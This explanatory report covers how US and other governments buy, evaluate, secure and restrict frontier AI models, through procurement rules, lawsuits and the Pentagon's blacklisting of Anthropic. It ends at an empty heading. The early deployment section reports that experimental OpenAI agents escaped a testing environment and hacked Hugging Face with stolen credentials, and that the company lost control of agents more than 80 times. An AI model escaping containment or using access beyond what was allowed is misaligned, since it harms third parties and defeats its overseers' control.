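# How governments buy, test, secure and stop frontier AI models

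## What governments can do before and during deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can draft a contract, write software and search a computer network for weaknesses, and its developer cannot fully predict what else it can do. Developers include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, and everyone else depends on a holder of the weights for access.

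Governments can intervene before an AI model does harm, as well as sue or fine its developer afterward. The news site Semafor reported that by the end of June 2026, the Trump administration had set up nominally voluntary reviews of new models, blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced systems, and asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved.

### The four stages of deployment

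Deployment means putting a model to use. It usually starts inside the company, before any release, when staff test the model and use it in their work. Selected partners, such as power grid operators, may get it next. The developer then opens a public service, in which customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. Not every model goes through all of these stages, since a company can publish weights on the first day or keep a model in-house permanently. A thief who copies the weights can also put a model beyond its developer's control at any point.

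While a company is using a model only internally, it can still change where the tests run, what the model can reach, how well the weights are guarded, and whether to release the model at all, but outsiders rarely know what is happening. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental models escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later.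 It also alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with models, so a model in internal use can be more dangerous than the version the public later gets. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but nobody disputes that the harm came before any release, so a government that began its oversight at release would have missed it.

Once selected partners have a model, the remaining decisions are who else gets it, in what order and how soon. Mistakes at this stage reach a limited number of organisations, all known to the developer. A public service may have millions of users, but the developer still controls the servers, so a government can press the developer to tighten safeguards, close accounts or switch the model off. Switching it off hurts customers who rely on it and does not undo what users have already done with it.

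Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A government can still prosecute people who misuse the model and help defenders prepare, but it has to make any decision about the model itself before the weights are published.

### Real-time and retrospective oversight

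Real-time oversight means that a government learns of a risk and can act before a model is released or while it is in use. Retrospective oversight takes place after harm or a breach, through lawsuits, fines or prosecution. Real-time oversight requires both knowledge of the risk and the power to act on it, and a scheme may provide only one.

The reporting duty that President Biden created in 2023 gave the US government information about powerful AI models but no power to block or delay their release. It was part of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers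 attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Until the department set another threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Even so, the duty drew a legal objection. Biden had imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents steer industry for national defence. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that Biden had no authority to use it to regulate AI. The objection has some force, but less than it would have had against a licensing scheme, because the Act lets the government collect information from industry and the duty required only information. Because the duty rested on a presidential order, President Trump could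 end it by revoking the whole order. He did so on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after the order was signed, and later notified Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

Retrospective and real-time oversight overlap when a model has already done harm and is still in use. In these cases, the purpose of each measure determines which kind it is. A fine for past harm is retrospective, while an order to change or stop the model is real-time, even if an accident prompted it.

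### Four roles, and the instruments that serve them

Governments deal with frontier models in four roles. As buyers, they pay for models and set terms for their use. As evaluators, they examine models' dangerous abilities and safeguards. As security actors, they protect models from theft and help defenders prepare for what the models can do. As emergency authorities, they restrict or stop a model when they believe the danger requires immediate action.

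A role is the purpose for which a government acts, and an instrument is the legal means it uses. Roles and instruments do not match one to one. An export control, which forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad without a licence, serves security when it stops a rival state from getting model weights. It served an emergency purpose in June 2026, when the US government used it against models that Anthropic was already selling. One document can also serve several roles. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, which is part of the government's role as a buyer. It also directs defence and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

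A government acting as a buyer may turn down a product for almost any reason, including price, but one acting as an emergency authority ought to show evidence of danger and say when the restriction will end. If officials use purchasing powers to pursue an emergency aim, they may avoid doing either.

### How much legal force

Instruments differ in how strongly they bind a company. The scale below runs from the weakest to the strongest.

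| Degree of force | What binds the company | What refusal costs in law |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Contract term | Its own agreement | Damages, or loss of the contract |
| Condition of access | Its need for something that others control, such as a market or early use of a model | It goes without |
| Order | A legal command addressed to it | Court enforcement and penalties |
| Criminal ban | A law that applies to everyone | Prosecution, with fines or prison |

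A licence is the strictest condition of access, since acting without one is itself unlawful. When officials suddenly impose a licence requirement on a single company for a product it already sells, they are in effect ordering it to stop selling the product until it gets the licence.

Criminal bans currently affect people who misuse models more than the companies that build them. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up the voluntary reviews, directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed using AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statutes it lists are existing laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud.

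The scale measures only legal force, and a request with no legal force can still put pressure on a company that believes stronger measures may follow. OpenAI could legally have refused the White House's request to limit its launch. But the administration had just restricted a competitor's products, and OpenAI may well have wondered what would happen if it refused. Semafor quoted Politico's description of the result as an "open-ended and confusing regulatory landscape".

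### Three borderline cases

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state accuses the company of breaking its Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its precautions, and of violating public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the community at large. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and the return of money that people lost. These remedies are ordinary retrospective oversight, but Attorney General Rob Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices for models it has not yet released. Such a court order would be real-time oversight of the earliest stage of deployment. Without a ruling, the lawsuit does not require OpenAI to change anything, and the company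 can contest it.

The case also shows how hard it is for a state to learn what happens inside a developer. OpenAI told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It points to a detailed technical report, an independent report that it commissioned, and stronger safeguards across its research systems. Even a quick lawsuit is slow compared with AI testing, which can go wrong in days. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

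By contrast, Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, concerns a product that had long been on sale. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, published by the Florida Attorney General's office, the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. By the time California filed its own suit, at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users.

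In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each is 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands count as orders because the FTC can ask a court to enforce them, but they compel only information, and the companies can keep running their models unchanged in the meantime.

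The FTC's authority here covers unfair or deceptive practices, so investigators look back at what companies did and compare it with what they told customers. The inquiry could still lead to changes in models already in use. Anthropic has warned investors that it might have to change how it designs its models as a result.

Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor can examine a model while it is in use and may see more than any regulator does. But its powers come from a contract with the company that pays it, and the government has only requested the audits. The arrangement becomes government oversight only if the findings reach officials who can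 act on them. A company that announced an audit and then skipped it could still face a claim like California's against OpenAI, which rests partly on public assurances that the state calls misleading.

### The main bodies

- CAISSI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It bore the name US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then CAISI until 2026.
- UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, is the government body that tests frontier models there.
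- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, leads the classified benchmarking that determines which models fall under Executive Order 14409.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers US export controls and grants export licences.
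- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy and helps to design the reviews before release.

### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duty.
- November 2023: Britain launches the institute now known as UK AISI.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models start to apply.
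- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary reviews before release.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.
- June 2026: A US export order leads Anthropic to take two models offline.
- June 2026: The White House asks OpenAI to limit its next release to approved users.
- June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI and Altman.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face.
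- 1 August 2026: The deadline falls for the classified benchmarking process and the framework for early government access.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and AI executives agree on voluntary safety standards, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
- 15 October 2026: The FTC confirms its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.
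- 15 October 2026: News emerges that the White House's AI task force has adopted its charter, from Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.
- 26 October 2026: The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the six companies' deadlines for hiring auditors and setting internal controls.

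## Buying AI and setting the terms of use

Procurement is how a government buys goods and services under contract. Officials use it as a policy tool when they add conditions beyond price and delivery, such as a duty to report changes to a model. A regulation applies to every company in its field, but these conditions bind only companies that choose to sell to the government. Most of the obligations end with the contract, though a few, such as deleting data, continue afterward.

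A president can change the buying rules quickly by instructing agencies, without asking Congress for a new law. President Trump did so in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set standards of truthfulness and political neutrality for the large language models (models that generate text) that agencies buy. A law imposing political neutrality on every chatbot in the country would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government has more freedom when choosing tools for its own staff, although courts limit the conditions it can attach to a contract.

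### From budget to renewal

A federal purchase starts with money from Congress and an agency's decision about what it needs. The main rules for the later steps are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Under the memo, a team from different parts of the agency lists the likely risks and makes a first judgement on whether the system will have "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services.

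The agency then chooses a contract vehicle, usually an existing agreement that lets many agencies order on terms already negotiated. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates discounts for all agencies under a programme called OneGov. In September 2026 it reached a 27-month agreement for discounted access to OpenAI's models, as Jamison (2026) reported in *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*. The deal replaced a flat fee with charges based on use, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, and came as similar agreements with Anthropic and Google were about to expire. An agency that has built its work around one model is in a weak position when a discount runs out, so M-25-22 directs agencies to seek clear prices and data and models they can move to another supplier.

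When agencies compare offers, they must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". For independent evaluations, they must use their own test data. This data should resemble what the system will handle in practice and should be hidden from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to pass the tests.

Once the contract has set the terms, a senior official must grant an authorisation to operate before the system goes live. In granting it, the official accepts the information security risk of running the system with government data. The authorisation does not assess whether the model gives accurate answers or suits the job, so the agency needs other tests for those.

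M-25-22 requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly after launch, for example every three or six months. OMB also encourages, but does not require, agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before introducing a new version, and return to the old version if the new one falls short. Such a term matters more for a hosted model than for installed software, because the developer can change the model on its own servers while the interface that agency staff use stays the same.

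M-25-22, published on 3 April 2025, applies to new contracts and to existing ones that agencies extend more than 180 days after that date. If an agency decides not to renew, it should work with the vendor to recover its data in a usable form.

### The rules in force

M-25-22 covers buying AI, and its companion memo, M-25-21, covers using it. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* observed that OMB kept much of the substance. M-25-21 requires agencies to provide human oversight of high-impact AI and offer remedies or appeals to the people it affects. According to the National Law Review, agencies must also stop or pause high-impact systems that do not meet the minimum requirements, publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year, and publicly explain any waivers. The White House still listed both memos in July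 2026, and later documents have added to them without replacing them.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, sets out two principles for putting the order on "woke" AI into practice. Truth-seeking calls for accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

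M-26-04 relies mostly on documents from vendors. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, the standing instructions that steer the model, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract for default.

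OMB's memo does not define how much bias is too much or name a test that all agencies must use, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own letter on the two principles in May. The memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

GSA has gone further by writing a standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. It issued the final version at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, and officials may add it to existing contracts. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI, as the law firm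 Wiley explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The table compares what the three purchasing documents let a buyer demand.

| Subject | M-25-22: AI in general | M-26-04: language models | GSA clause: language models handling government data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Access and time for the agency's own tests, or detailed results from the vendor | Bias tests and benchmark scores, if the agency asks | The government's own automated tests of the system in use |
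| Model changes | Notice before new features, where relevant | Updated documents, if the agency asks | Notice within seven days of finding a harmful change; early access to a replacement model |
| Data | No training of commercial models on non-public agency data without consent | No separate rule | Permanent deletion at the end, with written proof |
| Portability | Terms that make it practical to change vendors | No separate rule | A period in which the old and new models run side by side |
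| Permitted uses | Licence terms that fit the intended use | A copy of the vendor's acceptable use policy | Priority over conflicting vendor terms |
| Remedy | Depends on the contract | Termination for default | Suspension of use at any time |

The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors had trouble navigating AI guidance layered on top of ordinary purchasing rules, especially when they had to decide at what stage to assess a system's risks.

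### How firm the promises are

Some of the strongest entries in the table are qualified. Before replacing a model, a contractor need only make "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to the successor for at least 30 days for a major version change, or 15 days for a minor one. Zava (2026) points out this qualification in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post about what private buyers could copy from the clause. The contractor must also report a harmful change within seven days of identifying it, so a contractor that does not look for side effects could go a long time without having anything to report.

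Many agencies buy through resellers or software firms that do not control the underlying model. When a developer retires a model, such a contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor, but it cannot make the developer delay the retirement. Similarly, OMB concedes in M-26-04 that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

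The government's right to run its own tests looks more useful, because an agency can check the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. A vendor's published scores may come from a different version with different settings. The tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the clause does not supply staff who can design good tests, and an agency without them would get little use from a 30-day window.

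The right to suspend use is also strong, because the agency does not have to prove a breach first. But suspension affects only the government's own use. If testers found a dangerous fault, the developer could keep selling the same model to everyone else unless another authority stopped it.

### What the vendors changed

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much more demanding. Released in March, it would have put the clause into all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. According to *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), from the law blog Subject to Inquiry, contractors would have had to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and the systems would have been barred from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. If a developer barred customers from using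 its model for surveillance, for example, the government could have ignored the ban whenever the surveillance was legal.

GSA dropped the licence in its June redraft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other protections that contractors gained, including an exception for trade secrets and a chance to correct problems before termination for cause. The law firm PilieroMazza judged that the redraft covered fewer contractors but placed more detailed and enforceable duties on them.

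Large companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, still objected to the "unbiased AI" wording and to the possible exclusion of open-source models, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final text mostly drops the "unbiased AI" wording and instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first. GSA also capped a contractor's liability at 25 per cent of the affected order for the cost of removing its system after a termination for cause.

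GSA does not require contractors to pass rules about foreign control down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish their architecture, weights, code and data. The exception does not cover models with only their weights published. This distinction makes practical sense because a buyer who can inspect the training data and code can look for tampering that the weights alone would not easily reveal.

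GSA also strengthened its right to suspend a model. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems satisfactorily, and the final clause removes that limit. So the vendors won most on what they must promise about the model's behaviour and its permitted uses, and least on the government's freedom to stop using it. Will (2026) found in *'Hallelujah'* that some commenters on the drafts welcomed the result but still worried about how it would work.

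Vendors' usage policies appear to still apply where they do not conflict with the clause, so agencies have good reason to read them before signing. A vendor may later cite them when refusing a request.

### Military purchases

These civilian rules largely do not apply to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. M-25-22 excludes intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. M-26-04 also exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it where practicable. The armed forces have their own policies, including a directive on autonomous weapons, but the public sees much less of their contracts, so outsiders know less about the terms for models that help to plan attacks than about those for office chatbots.

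The Pentagon began buying frontier models on a large scale in July 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts paid for trial versions of AI agents for national security work.

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also said the models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards. A vendor that operates its own safeguards can block a forbidden request at once, but it can enforce a written promise only if it learns of a breach. On a classified network, it may never learn of one unless its own cleared staff can see how the customer uses the model. Disagreement over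 who sets such limits also led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

### The European model clauses

In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI. One set is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit, and a lighter set is for other systems. Public bodies may use or adapt the clauses but do not have to.

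The high-risk set of clauses follows the Act closely. Suppliers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. A buyer can therefore get some of the Act's protections by contract before the law requires them. The clauses do not cover payment, delivery or liability, which the parties must settle elsewhere in the contract.

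American buyers depend more on the contract than European buyers do. No federal statute requires a developer to warn customers that a new model is less truthful than the old one, so without a clause like GSA's an agency would have no right to that warning. European buyers can rely on the Act, and their duties under it still apply if a supplier refuses a contract term. But the GSA clause deals more directly with the problem many agencies now face, hosted language models that change every few months.

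### Evidence of effects

Auditors have measured how much AI agencies use far better than what contract terms achieve. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 11 agencies. Reported uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

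These figures show that purchasing rules now affect many more systems than they did a few years ago. But the figures count a small trial the same as a tool with thousands of users. They also depend on agencies reporting accurately, and an earlier GAO audit, published in December 2023, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it checked. An agency that does not know which AI systems it has can hardly monitor them or tell whether a vendor has changed one.

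There is also little direct evidence on whether government terms change the models sold to everyone. The best evidence comes from the building industry. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard called LEED with similar cities that had no such rule. Private developers in cities with the rule adopted the standard more often, even though the rule did not apply to them, and more local building professionals trained in it.

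This happened partly because public demand created a supply of trained architects and contractors, whom private clients could then hire. AI may work differently, because a developer can give the government a separately configured model at little extra cost and leave the public version unchanged. Spillovers seem more likely for things a company builds once and uses for all its customers, such as test suites, documentation and a system for announcing changes, than for politically contentious features such as neutrality, where other customers may want something else.

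### What a buyer must check in use: the strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much can depend on checking AI systems after buying them. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

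Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so the press accounts remain the main public evidence of the cause.

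If those accounts are right, a test of the model alone might have missed the problem. A model can summarise a target file accurately and still identify a school as a target, if the file describes what stood on the site years earlier. The buyer therefore has to check the age and source of the data as well as the model's output, and make sure that warnings reach someone with the authority to stop a strike.

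Human review needs the same scrutiny. A contract or policy that only requires a human decision does not ensure that the person has the time and information to disagree with the system. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though this doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a given target, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. A buyer could test reviewers by adding known errors to exercises without telling them and counting how many they catch.

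Investigators also need records. The GSA clause, which took effect almost eight months after the strike, requires contractors to summarize the steps an AI agent took and the sources it retrieved, as far as the system records them. GSA cautions that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", as Zava notes. A record of sources could still show whether a system had used an old file and whether anyone had a newer one. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published such a record for Minab.

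## When the buyer blacklists a supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that cannot agree on terms with a supplier can decline to buy from it, end a contract, or bar other organisations from using it. The supplier loses a possible sale in the first case and expected income in the second, usually on terms set out in the contract. Barring others can cost the supplier far more than the government ever paid, because it loses private customers too. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could have settled a dispute with Anthropic by declining to buy, but it also chose to bar other organisations from using the company.

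### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

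In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI now makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

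The Pentagon's wording would let the military use Claude for anything the law and its own policies allowed, while Anthropic's would let a company forbid some legal uses. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room for compromise.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, although the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

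In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

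Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here". Days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

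Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon also ended its own contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled them after the notice, but government lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies only to the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system to spy on it or disrupt it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also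 tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) confirms that its case in Washington concerned a notice under this section. Heads of civilian agencies can use it too, and it is not confined to national security systems. Its definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and does not mention an adversary. It also requires written findings on necessity and less intrusive measures. A supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, but if national security urgently requires it, an agency head can act first, as Hegseth did, and hear the supplier afterwards.

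The 2018 Act is also why two courts heard the dispute. It lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic did so on 9 March, and the same day it sued in a San Francisco trial court over the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

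The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin froze the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. So for most of 2026, only the exclusion under the 2018 Act was in force.

### The San Francisco ruling: unlawful retaliation

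In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism. Her main evidence was the government's own statements. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Lin found that the government had not proved this.

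She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering covert sabotage, not an openly stated position on contract terms. The procedure was also faulty. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the contract negotiator, although the regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the penalties took effect, which violated its right to due process. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

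Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had not taken final action. She did not order anyone to buy Claude, and she wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The Washington ruling: ample support

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its information systems as a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract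 allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favours more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In the majority's view, the president and the secretary are responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

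Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

The two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes, since "any person" covers more than "an adversary", but their accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin viewed the government as punishing Anthropic for what it told the press, while the majority in Washington thought the government excluded the company because it refused to sign contract terms.

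The table sets out who had to stop using Claude under each measure, and where the law stood in late November 2026.

| Measure | Who has to stop | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a new contract | The Pentagon | Allowed |
| Ending an existing contract | The Pentagon | Allowed under ordinary purchasing rules |
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Pentagon and its contractors, on national security systems | Struck down by Lin |
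| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors, on Pentagon information systems | Upheld; rehearing request pending |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Anyone doing business with the military | Struck down by Lin |

### Since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

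The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling in San Francisco also make a rehearing more plausible.

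The San Francisco case may continue too. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government would probably appeal. Its earlier appeal against Lin's March order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The government's argument

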